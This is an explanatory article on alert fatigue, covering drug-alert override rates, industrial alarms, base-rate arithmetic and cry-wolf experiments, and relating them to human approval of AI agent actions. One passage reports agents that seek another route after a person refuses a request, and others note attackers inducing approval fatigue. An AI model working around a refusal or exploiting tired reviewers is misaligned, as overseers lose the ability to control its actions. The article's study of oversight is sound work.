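# Alert Fatigue and Override Rates: How Often Can a System Ask for Human Review?

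## What alerts, overrides and escalations are

Alert fatigue is a decline in how well people respond to alerts, caused by receiving too many of them or too many irrelevant ones. Most of the research concerns hospitals, where software warns clinicians about risky drug orders, and control rooms in refineries and power stations, where alarms sound when a measurement goes out of range. Alert fatigue is now also a concern for autonomous systems such as driverless cars and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision), because many of them stop at certain points and ask a person what to do. A person can give only so many careful answers in a day, and hospitals and control rooms have the longest record of what happens when a system requests more than that.

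### One drug order

An alert is a message from a system prompting a person to consider a possible problem. In hospitals, alerts come from clinical decision support, software that checks orders and patient records and warns or advises the clinician. It runs in the background as doctors enter prescriptions.

Suppose a doctor wants to give vitamin K to a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner that vitamin K counteracts. She selects the patient, confirms the diagnosis, searches for the medicine and enters the dose, route and duration. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes this sequence for the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul.

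Zhang, Long and colleagues (2016), in *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals*, built a table of rules for a 2,600-bed hospital in Shanxi. When a doctor submits an order, the ordering system passes it to a rule engine, which checks it against entries such as "Interaction (Warfarin, Vitamin K)". Other entries limit the daily dose, specify how the drug is given, or rule out a drug for patients with a particular disease. If the order breaks a rule, the engine returns an alert, which the screen displays as a warning.

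The doctor can now cancel the order, change it, or override the alert, which means going ahead despite it. Jung and colleagues counted an alert as followed if the doctor deleted the drug or changed the dose or route as the alert required, and as overridden if the doctor kept the original order. Unlike a dose alert, an interaction alert can't be resolved by changing the dose or route, so the doctor has to give up the drug or override. The override rate is the share of alerts that clinicians override, and the acceptance rate is the share they follow.

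Overriding an alert takes more effort in some hospitals than in others. The Seoul system shows its alerts as a line of text on the order screen and does not interrupt the doctor. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a pop-up window at Hokkaido University Hospital that doctors need a password to get past.

An override is not in itself a mistake. Doctors give vitamin K on purpose to reverse warfarin when a patient is bleeding, so a warning that the two drugs counteract each other is correct but doesn't help them. *Overriding drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems*, on the US patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, summarises a review of 34 studies that found overrides are very common. In the primary-care study *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, just over two-thirds of the overrides of interaction alerts were appropriate.

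The number of alerts depends at least as much on the rule table as on what doctors prescribe. Many hospitals buy their table from a commercial vendor, and in 2019 the Seoul hospital switched vendors. The share of orders for the painkiller ketorolac that set off an alert fell from 62.2% to 8.3%, while for one strength of sodium bicarbonate it rose from 0.1% to 57.5%. Across all orders the alert rate rose only from 12.6% to 14.1%. In Shanxi, where the pharmacists wrote rules for only 150 widely used and error-prone drugs, the software raised 18,666 alerts on 2.7 million orders, fewer than one per hundred. The two hospitals counted orders differently and treated different patients, so the comparison is rough, but a gap that wide suggests that a hospital largely chooses how many alerts its software raises.

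### One process alarm

In industrial plants and at the bedside, an alert is usually called an alarm, and engineering standards define the word narrowly. According to *Alarm Management*, a guide to the standard ISA-18.2 by the consultancy exida, an alarm is a sound or visible signal to the operator that indicates a malfunction or abnormal condition and requires a timely response. A limit that only logs data is therefore not an alarm, nor is a message for the maintenance crew or a notice that a pump has stopped normally. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, adds that every alarm should have a defined response and that operators need enough time to carry it out before the condition gets worse.

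A system generates an alarm when a measurement, such as the pressure in a vessel, passes a setpoint that engineers have fixed. IOGP's *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), a report by the oil and gas producers' association on what drilling crews can learn from nuclear plants, describes the steps that follow. The system records the time, parameter and location, then assigns a priority. It can also filter out alarms that mean nothing in the plant's present state, such as low discharge pressure at a pump that is switched off. Faults that only a technician can repair go to a maintenance workstation.

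The remaining alarms reach the operator. In an older nuclear control room, a backlit tile starts to flash and a horn sounds. On a computer display, the alarm takes up one line of a list. That line can show the parameter, the time, the setpoint and the current value, according to *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, the manual the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses to judge control rooms. When the operator presses a button to acknowledge the alarm, the horn stops and the tile changes from flashing to a steady light, which stays on until the pressure is back in range.

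Acknowledging an alarm changes the signal but not the pressure. To deal with the pressure, the operator uses a response procedure, which lists the possible causes, what the plant does automatically and what the operator has to do. Operators do not always reach that step. Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* cites a 1984 finding by Zwaga and Veldkamp that operators tend to acknowledge oscillating alarms, which switch on and off as a value hovers around the alarm limit, before working out where they come from. On some panels, acknowledging an alarm turns its light steady, which makes it hard to see which alarm came last.

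In a control room, the closest equivalent to an override is acknowledging an alarm and doing nothing about it, since there is no order to push through. At the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma, the day and night drillers went further and switched off the whole alarm system before a blowout in 2018. IOGP thinks they probably did so because of a stream of non-critical alarms.

### Asking a person to decide

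Escalation means that an automated system passes a decision to a person before continuing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that AI agents in current products commonly pause before a consequential action, present structured information to a person, and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. Products differ in how much the person can do. Amazon's Bedrock Agents has one mode in which the user confirms a proposed action and another that returns control to the user, who can then change the details or add missing context. Products also differ in what triggers the pause. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that Microsoft's Agent Framework supports escalation when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold.

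A conflict between the system's own rules is another possible trigger. Research on software agents calls a rule that requires or forbids something a norm, and two norms conflict when they require incompatible actions. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) covers two forms of conflict, and in both the agent will break one of the norms. Two obligations conflict if they call for actions that exclude each other, and an obligation conflicts with a prohibition if both apply to the same action at overlapping times.

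*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) mentions a patient, Karli, and the question of whether to share her medical records with her mother. Suppose a hospital program handles such requests under two rules. It must send records to any relative the patient has named as a carer, and it must not release records the patient has marked confidential. Karli named her mother as a carer in March and marked her file confidential in June. When her mother requests the file, the program cannot follow both rules, so it stops, shows both entries to a records officer and waits for a decision.

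The designers could have avoided the stop by writing a third rule under which the later instruction wins, and much of the work on norm conflicts has a similar aim. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) presents a way to decide in advance which norms to keep, modify or drop, so that the agent need not reason about the conflicts while it works. Escalation then handles the conflicts that nobody settled beforehand. Some will always remain because, as *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* points out, people keep adding exceptions to instructions they gave earlier.

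Real escalations are often requests for a simple fact. On January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The car's software needed the answer to tell which rule applied; the rules themselves did not conflict. The assistant answered no, and that answer led the car to drive past the bus, which had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, according to preliminary findings by US accident investigators reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign that fatigue played a part.

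### A warning and a request

A drug alert concerns an order the clinician has already decided to place. She knows the patient and has a reason for the order, and the alert adds one consideration that she may or may not have weighed. If she dismisses it, the order still rests on her own judgement. An escalation concerns an action a machine proposes to take. The person who receives it has made no plan, may have been busy with something else, and has to work out from the request what the machine was doing and why it stopped. If that person clicks without reading, nobody has judged whether the action should go ahead.

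The easy click still lets the action go ahead in both cases. Dismissing the alert lets the order through, and approving the request sets the agent going again. Saying no takes more work. The clinician has to find another treatment, and the reviewer of an AI agent may have to deal with further attempts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, explains that agents look for another route after a refusal. One interviewee refused several requests in a row, watched the agent carry on by a different approach, and could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. People under time pressure are therefore likely to drift towards yes. Reflexive dismissal is clearing an alert or approving a request without weighing its content.

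A doctor can ignore a line of text on the order screen and carry on working, but a machine that has requested a ruling stays idle until someone replies. Too many requests therefore cause delay even when every answer is careful. When rules conflict, the reviewer also has no safe choice. Releasing Karli's records breaks one rule and withholding them breaks the other, so a prompt that shows a single proposed action with an Approve button would hide that rejecting the action also breaks a rule.

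### What could limit the number of requests

Three things could limit how often a system can usefully ask: the reviewer's time, the share of requests that matter, and habit.

Time is the easiest demand on a reviewer to calculate. If a system sends ten requests an hour and each takes three minutes to judge, the reviewer's utilisation, or the share of time spent on requests, is 50%. At the Shanxi hospital, doctors submitted about 4,970 drug orders a day, and pharmacists had to check them all. At one minute each, checking a single day's orders would take about 83 hours. The rule set raised about 34 alerts a day and sent them to the doctors, who could correct many errors before a pharmacist saw them.

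Even a reviewer with plenty of time may be sent the wrong things to review. The positive predictive value of alerts is the share that point to a real problem. For requests, the equivalent is the share in which a careful person would do something other than approve. If that share is 2%, someone who approves everything without reading is right 98% of the time. Microsoft has argued, in a submission that the Singapore Consensus cites, that agents should send people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions. That would raise the share if the agent can identify them.

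Even reviewers with enough time can become habituated, meaning that they respond less to a signal because it has been repeated. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who receives five requests and reads each of them with one who has reached the three-hundredth routine approval and lets a malicious action through. It concludes that the safest rate of escalation is below "escalate everything", so a system that asks more often can be less safe. This result comes from a model that assumes attention declines with each request, not from tests on people. Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in submissions to the US government, and Google DeepMind expects attackers to induce it deliberately.

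The three limits are hard to tell apart from outside. A reviewer who approves 98% of requests may be short of time, may have stopped reading, or may have received almost nothing worth refusing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings show. The paper proposes measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also proposes slipping in harmless but materially wrong proposals, blocked before they can take effect, to see whether reviewers notice.

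## How often clinicians override drug alerts, and what an override means

Clinicians override most of the drug alerts they see. Researchers have published override rates for more than 25 years, so the rates are fairly well documented. A given rate is harder to interpret, because a clinician who weighs every alert can leave the same log as one who clicks through them all.

### The override rate in four reviews

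In 2006 van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on drug alerts, nine of which gave numbers. Doctors overrode 49% to 96% of alerts, though that range leaves out a few lower results. At one teaching hospital doctors overrode only 27% of serious overdose alerts, and a primary-care study in Montreal found rates of 35% for drug interactions and 43% for contraindications. Van der Sijs and colleagues attribute the Montreal figures to a separate "toxicity" category, which also contained interactions and contraindications and in which doctors overrode 84% of alerts. They also mention a proposal, made without explanation, to cap the override rate at 40%.

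*Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) is a meta-analysis that screened 1,873 records and combined the results of 16 studies. It estimated an override rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 85% to 95%. I², which estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance, was 100%. The 90% is therefore an average over places that differ a great deal, and it is a poor guide to the rate at any one hospital.

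The review of 34 studies that AHRQ PSNet summarises also concerns interaction alerts, and reports override rates of 55% to 98%. The largest review so far is *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025). Its pooled override rate for interaction alerts across 44 studies is 79.8% (confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in single studies range from 55.4% to 95.7%. The paper was submitted to *JMIR Human Factors* in November 2025, and the publisher's preprint server still listed it as unreviewed in March 2026, so its figures deserve somewhat less weight than those of the 2024 meta-analysis.

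### Why the figures differ

Two reviews' pooled estimates of what looks like the same quantity differ by ten percentage points. The reviews drew on different sets of studies, and those studies differ in what they count.

The measured override rate can depend heavily on how an override is defined. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, studied alerts in the same Seoul emergency department as Jung and colleagues. An earlier study there counted only the orders that the computer log showed as unchanged, and found a rate of 61.9%. Park and colleagues also counted an override if the same prescription was ordered again for the same patient within 48 hours, and found a rate of 92.9%. Their sample had 200 alerts that the log listed as overridden and 182 that it listed as followed, but at least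 155 of those 182 were overrides under the wider definition. The definition doesn't account for the whole rise, since the team deliberately picked 20 medication alerts that doctors often override, and the hospital's change of vendor may also have had an effect.

Override rates also depend on the mix of alerts. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4.4 million alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh over two and a half years, of which doctors overrode 95.2%. Almost 80% of these were duplicate-drug warnings. For example, a doctor who wanted to give nine milligrams of warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, and the software could treat each added strength as a duplicate. The overall rate therefore mostly reflects how doctors responded to one kind of alert. They overrode 49.3%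 of alerts about newly recorded drug allergies.

Clinicians in the same units can also respond quite differently to different alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, including one from six intensive care units in Boston, where staff overrode 97.1% of alerts about kidney function and 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for elderly patients. Override rates also vary with the software. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found much higher rates of both alerts and overrides in a commercial system than in the older one it replaced.

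### Four cases behind one number

Park and colleagues used a framework from earlier research to sort their 382 alerts by whether the alert was justified and whether the doctor followed or overrode it. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the patients' records and decided whether each alert suited the patient and whether the doctor had responded correctly.

| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode the alert |
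|---|---|---|
| **Alert justified** | 13 (useful warning) | 15 (missed warning) |
| **Alert not justified** | 8 (needless change) | 340 (appropriate override) |

In the remaining six cases the alert was unjustified and the panel could not decide whether the doctor had responded well.

The override rate counts all the alerts that clinicians override, whether or not the alerts were justified. Suppose two doctors each receive 100 alerts, ten of them justified, and each overrides 90, for an override rate of 90%. One follows exactly the ten justified alerts. The other follows ten at random while clearing the screen, and on average catches one of the ten real problems.

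Even the share of correct responses can mislead. The Seoul panel judged that the doctors had responded correctly to 353 of the 382 alerts, or 92.4%. But 354 of the alerts were unjustified, so a doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have scored slightly higher.

The Seoul doctors followed 13 of the 28 justified alerts (46%) and 8 of the 354 unjustified ones (2%). That difference would be very unlikely if they never read the alerts, though they still did not follow more than half of the justified ones. However, the numbers are small, and the panel counted an alert as justified only if it had helped the doctor with the order. This made followed alerts more likely to count as justified, which probably exaggerates how well the doctors told the two kinds apart.

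Doctors sometimes override an alert because they want the interaction, as when they give vitamin K to reverse warfarin, but they can also have good reasons to override when they don't want it. Van der Sijs lists a short course of treatment, a patient who has tolerated the drug before, the lack of a good alternative, and an allergy record that is wrong or a medication list that is out of date. A doctor who cancels a sound order because of an alert has made a medication error. Unjustified overrides can come from ignoring the alert, misunderstanding it or clicking the wrong option.

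Hospitals sometimes ask doctors to record why they overrode an alert, which ought to help distinguish considered overrides from reflexive ones. In Riyadh, doctors chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides and "Physician Approved Override" for another 43.3%, which only restates that a physician overrode the alert. A few typed something in the free-text box, but 68% of those entries were strings such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". These strings show that doctors dismissed the box reflexively. They are weaker evidence that doctors dismissed the alert the same way, since a doctor may have read the warning, correctly decided it didn't apply, and then resented having to explain. Two pharmacists reviewed 307 of the Riyadh overrides and judged 79.5% appropriate.

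More direct evidence comes from a survey of British general practitioners that van der Sijs cites, in which 22% admitted to overriding interaction alerts without checking them. The true share may be higher, since some respondents may not have admitted it.

### How panels judge an override

In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, a group of physicians, pharmacists and sometimes nurses writes criteria for judging overrides of each type of alert. They base the criteria on guidelines and their own experience, and revise them until everyone agrees. Reviewers, often two working separately, then apply the criteria to a sample of overrides, using the patients' charts. They usually settle disagreements by discussion or by consulting a third person.

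The reviewers mostly agree with each other. The usual measure is kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and the reviewed studies report values from 0.79 to 0.97. The Seoul panel reached only 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded correctly. Kappa tends to be low when almost every case falls into the same category, as 92% did there, so the figure may overstate how much the reviewers differed. A high kappa shows only that two people read the criteria the same way, and the criteria could still be wrong.

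The share of overrides judged appropriate varies far more between studies than between reviewers. In the studies that Poly and colleagues list, it ranges from zero to 84% for interaction alerts and from 12% to 87.5% for kidney alerts, but is at least 83% for allergy alerts. The zero for interaction alerts comes from only 15 overrides, and in every case the doctor's stated reason was that the warning was inaccurate. O'Sullivan and colleagues report a similar spread for interaction alerts, with between 3.2% and over 90% of overrides inappropriate.

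Some of the spread in these figures comes from sampling. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which judged about two-thirds of overrides appropriate, covers 24,849 interaction alerts, 40% of which doctors accepted. It checked eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so the two-thirds figure describes heavy overriders. Another study that Poly and colleagues list, by largely the same research team and also from outpatient care in 2009 to 2011, found that doctors overrode about 60% of interaction alerts as well, but judged only 12% of the overrides appropriate. In Riyadh, the pharmacists sampled similar numbers of most types of alert, so duplicate warnings made up 12% of their sample but 80% of all alerts. Their 79.5% therefore cannot be applied to all 4.2 million overrides.

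The criteria for judging an override appropriate are often generous. Reviewers may count an override as appropriate if the doctor gave an acceptable reason, such as "will monitor as recommended". Poly and colleagues point out that nothing confirms the doctor did the monitoring. They give the example of digoxin, a heart drug whose blood level needs checking once the patient also takes verapamil.

A more basic limit is that a panel judges whether the decision was right for the patient, and a decision can be right by luck. If a doctor clears an alert unread and it happened to be irrelevant, the panel records an appropriate override. That is the correct answer for someone who wants to know whether patients are safe, but it gives too favourable a picture of whether human review would catch the next dangerous order.

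### Whether overrides harm patients

Most overrides cause no harm that researchers can find. In three early studies that van der Sijs reviewed, adverse events followed 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overrides. Two of these studies also reported preventable events, which followed 0.8% of overrides in one and none in the other. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) describes a later study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care. Most of the overrides it examined were appropriate. It found seven adverse drug events (injuries from a medicine), which were more likely after inappropriate overrides.

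The most cited figures come from the Boston study of six intensive care units, which ran from July 2016 to April 2017. Two pharmacists judged 2,448 overrides and found 81.6% appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not know those verdicts, then looked for injuries among patients who had received the drug. Poly and colleagues report 16.5 definite or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

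The original study gives the same two numbers, but they match the plain averages of the rates for its five types of alert, so the 21 overridden alerts about elderly patients count as much as the roughly 1,800 about interactions. Within each type, harm was more frequent after inappropriate overrides, for example 11.4 against 2.0 for interactions and 30.8 against zero for kidney alerts. The link between inappropriate overrides and harm is therefore better supported than its exact size. The reviewers considered only four of the 56 events definite. Many of the rest were changes on a heart tracing that signal a risk of dangerous rhythms, and the researchers acknowledge that other studies might not count these as injuries. One patient with such a tracing on admission had a cardiac arrest after an override and died a few days later. The reviewers thought the drug might have contributed.

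Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose‑Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, studied overdose alerts in the same hospital's intensive care units. Staff overrode 93.0% of them, and reviewers found 88.8% of the overrides appropriate. All 262 overrides for insulin infusions were appropriate, but 25 of the 45 for the antibiotic ceftazidime were not. The paper reports 5.0 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones.

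The 5.0 comes from a single event among 20 orders. Patients received the drug after only 20 of the 159 inappropriate overrides, compared with 791 of the 1,259 appropriate ones, and ten events followed those 791. The paper reports the difference as highly significant, but if the eleven events had been spread at random over the 811 orders, there would still be about a one in four chance of at least one falling among the 20. The orders that never reached a patient are more informative. Wong and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses or the doctors themselves caught many of the mistakes after the override. If so, hospitals stay fairly safe despite poor responses to alerts because other people check the order later, and the same override rate could lead to more harm in a setting without those checks.

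None of these studies can show that overrides cause harm, because they are observational. Very sick patients receive more drugs, set off more alerts and suffer more injuries whether or not doctors override the alerts. The Boston researchers partly corrected for this by adjusting for age, sex and an organ failure score. Few others have tried, since only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues collected included clinical outcomes.

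### An overdose at UCSF

Wong and colleagues examined overdose alerts and found 15 overridden alerts for apparent typing errors, such as an extra zero or a dose entered by weight when the doctor meant a fixed amount. In his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015), Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes how such a mistake harmed a patient at his hospital.

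In July 2013 a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease came to UCSF for a colonoscopy. At home he took one double-strength tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day. Each tablet contains 160 milligrams of the ingredient doctors use to set the dose. He weighed 38.6 kilograms, and the hospital required orders by weight for children under 40 kilograms, so the doctor entered five milligrams per kilogram, which came to 193 milligrams. No tablet has that strength, so the pharmacist asked her to re-enter the order as 160 milligrams. She reopened it and typed 160, but the unit was still milligrams per kilogram. The software multiplied 160 by the boy's weight and produced an order for 38½ tablets.

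An overdose alert appeared on the doctor's screen. She took it for another of the unimportant warnings she saw all day and clicked past it. The pharmacist also got an alert and approved the order, and a robot packed the tablets. The nurse thought the number was strange, but she reasoned that a doctor and a pharmacist had already checked it, and the bar-code system confirmed that the packets matched the order. The boy took all 38½ tablets. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

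Both alerts were justified, but in the override log they would look like any other dismissed overdose warning. Neither the doctor nor the pharmacist knowingly accepted the risk, because neither knew that the order was for 38½ tablets. Wachter notes that the alert for a dose 39 times too high looked much the same as one for a dose slightly over the limit. The later checks, which seem to have stopped most of the mistaken orders in Boston, failed here partly because each person took the earlier approvals as evidence that the order was correct. The bar-code scan missed the error because it could only compare the tablets with the order, which was itself wrong.

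### The dispute over how to measure alert fatigue

The doctor at UCSF seems a clear case of alert fatigue, but researchers have no agreed way to show that it is present at a hospital. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined how systematic reviews of alerts measured fatigue. Only one of the 22 reviews it included gave an operational definition, meaning a stated test for whether fatigue is present, and that review used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Twelve reviews reported the number of alerts, ten reported override rates, and three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

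Treating override rates as a measure of alert fatigue can lead a hospital to the wrong remedy. Ray and colleagues argue that clinicians with alert fatigue would dismiss all kinds of alerts at similar rates, so the most relevant kind would have the most inappropriate overrides. If the rates differ sharply between kinds, clinicians may instead be misjudging a particular alert, or its design may be poor. Showing that alert less often would not fix either problem and could remove warnings clinicians need. By this test, staff in the Boston units don't appear to have stopped distinguishing between alerts, since the rates there ranged from 2.3% to 97.1%. They could still have been tired of the kinds they overrode most.

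Kane-Gill and colleagues, whose 2017 review was the only one with a definition, suggested a better approach for future studies, which would measure the rate of inappropriate overrides together with signs of mental overload or desensitisation, using existing workload questionnaires. Ray and colleagues propose following clinicians over time instead. A hospital would first establish how often clinicians respond appropriately, and would diagnose fatigue if that share fell significantly and stayed down after analysts had allowed for other causes, such as a busy season. They say the proposal is hypothetical and still needs testing.

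Tracking the share of appropriate responses over time has the advantage of measuring a change in people, which is what the word fatigue implies. But a hospital that has run alerts for years may have no baseline from before its staff became fatigued, and a new vendor's rule table could shift the share without any change in the staff. Panels would also have to review charts repeatedly.

In the Seoul study, doctors responded appropriately to 92.4% of alerts, but they would have reached about 92.7% by overriding every alert without reading it. When so few alerts are justified, the proposed measure could stay level even if doctors stopped paying attention. To avoid this, it would have to count only responses to justified alerts, which made up 28 of the 382 alerts in the Seoul sample.

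## Why most alerts are unnecessary, and how people respond to unreliable ones

In the Seoul study, only 28 of 382 alerts were justified. The share could be that low even if the rules were good, because dangerous orders are rare and even an accurate test for a rare problem mostly flags safe cases.

### The arithmetic of rare problems

Suppose clinicians place 100,000 drug orders and one in 1,000 is dangerous (the base rate). Suppose also that the software raises an alert on 95% of the dangerous orders (its sensitivity) and raises no alert on 95% of the safe ones (its specificity).

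| | Dangerous orders | Safe orders | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| **No alert** | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alerts point to a real problem, a positive predictive value of 1.9%. A perfect reviewer would follow those 95 and override the other 4,995, or 98.1%. The pooled override rates for interaction alerts are lower, at about 80% and 90%, so those rates alone are not evidence of carelessness.

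The general formula divides the true alerts by all the alerts, each as a share of all orders:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. An alert multiplies the odds of danger by the sensitivity divided by the false-alert rate, which here is 95% ÷ 5%, or 19. A factor of 19 is strong evidence, but the odds started at 1 to 999, so an alert raises them only to 19 to 999, or about 1 to 53.

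Better sensitivity would hardly help, since even software that caught every dangerous order would have a positive predictive value of only 2.0%. Nearly all the alerts come from safe orders, which are far more numerous, so raising the specificity from 95% to 99.9% would bring the value to 49%. The base rate matters just as much: if one order in 20 were dangerous, half of the original software's alerts would be correct. A hospital can therefore make a rule's alerts more reliable by applying it only to patients for whom the danger is fairly common, such as those with failing kidneys.

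A hospital can also raise the threshold for an alert, but it then misses more real problems. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that most warnings can be false even when a very sensitive detector uses a very strict threshold. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical model of such detectors, can be used to estimate the tradeoff. In its simplest form, the software gives each order a danger score, and the scores of safe and dangerous orders form two overlapping bell curves. If the curves are as far apart as the 95% figures imply, raising the threshold until half the alerts are real reduces the number of alerts from 5,090 to about 100, but the software then misses about 50 dangerous orders instead of five.

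### When checking an alert pays

Checking an alert takes time, and it only does any good when the alert is real. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is real, *C* the cost of a check and *L* the loss that the check would prevent. On average a check saves *p* × *L*, so it pays only if

*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

This assumes that a check always finds the problem. If it finds the problem half the time, *p* has to be twice as high.

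Suppose a doctor needs one minute to check an alert, and 1.9% of her alerts are real. She spends about 54 minutes for each dangerous order she finds. If a pharmacist usually catches these errors later, and an error she lets through takes her half an hour of phone calls and corrections on average, then checking saves her time only if more than 1 in 30 alerts (3.3%) are real. Ignoring them is therefore rational for her. It may not be rational for the hospital, because her half hour leaves out what the patient and the pharmacist lose. If their losses are equivalent to another two hours on average, the threshold falls to 1 in 150 (0.7%), and every alert is worth checking.

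Now suppose the alerts concern overdoses that can cause a seizure, and the doctor would spend a week's work, or 2,400 minutes, to prevent one. The threshold is then 0.04%, so checking would be worthwhile even if only one alert in 1,000 were real. A doctor who ignored these alerts would be acting against her own priorities.

People can apply the rule to each kind of alert only if the kinds look different. The overdose alerts at UCSF looked much alike, so the doctor responded to each as if it were an average one, and the average alert probably wasn't worth much of her time.

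She also had to estimate *p* from experience, which is misleading when events are rare. If 1.9% of alerts are real, about four in ten doctors will find no real ones among their first 50. They could reasonably conclude that the alerts are worthless, even though *p* is high enough to justify checking whenever the possible harm is serious.

### Crying wolf in the laboratory

People who have experienced many false alarms tend to respond slowly to later alarms or ignore them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) cites Breznitz's 1984 work on the psychology of false alarms for the idea. It also summarises an experiment by Getty and colleagues, in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were real, but were clearly slower when only 25% were.

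In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding hand-eye coordination task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% responded to all the alarms or to none.

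Matching does worse than the better of two simple policies, always responding and never responding. If 75% of alarms are real, someone who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Matching doesn't become the better choice when missed problems are more serious. The average loss changes in a straight line as the response rate goes from zero to 100%, so one of the two ends is always at least as good as anything in between. Responding to only some alarms makes sense only if a person can tell which are more likely to be real.

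Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments on how people respond to alarms with and without a way to tell whether they are correct. In these, 256 students operated a simulated chemical plant, doing mental arithmetic to order chemicals while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. A red light marked a container as faulty, and the student could send it for rework or let it pass. In every condition, the alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only the base rate of faulty containers, from about one in 19 to about four in five, which moved the positive predictive value from 10% to 90%.

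The 56 students in the first experiment could not check whether an alarm was real, but they had practised with feedback and had seen the alarm's true error rates. When 70% or 90% of alarms were real, most students responded to nearly all of them. When 10%, 30% or 50% were real, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of the alarms, another 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so when only 10% of alarms were real, ignoring one gained 1.6 points on average and responding to it lost 1.6. Students who ignored the alarms were following the incentives, and they also had more time for the chemical orders. Matching was much less common here than in the study by Bliss and colleagues. The clear information about error rates may have reduced it, and a later review by Bliss found more all-or-none responding in studies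 where people couldn't check the alarms.

In the second experiment, 80 students could check a container by opening an image that always showed whether it was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't work on the orders. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students checked most of them, no student ignored nearly all of them, and 98% of their decisions about alarms were correct.

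Checking left the students less time for their other task. With low-value alarms they completed about 61 orders per block of trials, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Each order earned 1.5 points, so eight seconds of checking lost them roughly 1.2 points. Checking an alarm instead of ignoring it gained about the same amount in correct decisions when 30% of alarms were real, but only 0.4 points when 10% were. By the rule for when checking is worthwhile, these students checked too much. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people would rather risk acting on a false alarm than missing a real one, even when both errors carry the same penalty, and that the story about a chemical plant may have encouraged this.

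Making each check take 14 seconds barely changed the pattern in the third experiment. In the fourth, adding a third task led students to ignore most alarms when 10% were real, and three of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90%. Students still checked most alarms when 30% were real.

A quick check with a clear answer can therefore keep people attentive to alarms that are mostly false, but a heavy workload can undo much of the benefit. The experiments don't show how long the effect would last, since each block of trials took about 13 minutes. The alarms were also real at least 10% of the time, five times as often as in the drug example. Drug alerts are also harder to check, because the doctor may have to search a patient's record and may still not know the answer.

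When people can't check an alarm and a miss would be far worse than a false alarm, Manzey and colleagues recommend a rule that they respond every time. Airline pilots usually have such a rule for the system that warns them of a possible collision with another aircraft.

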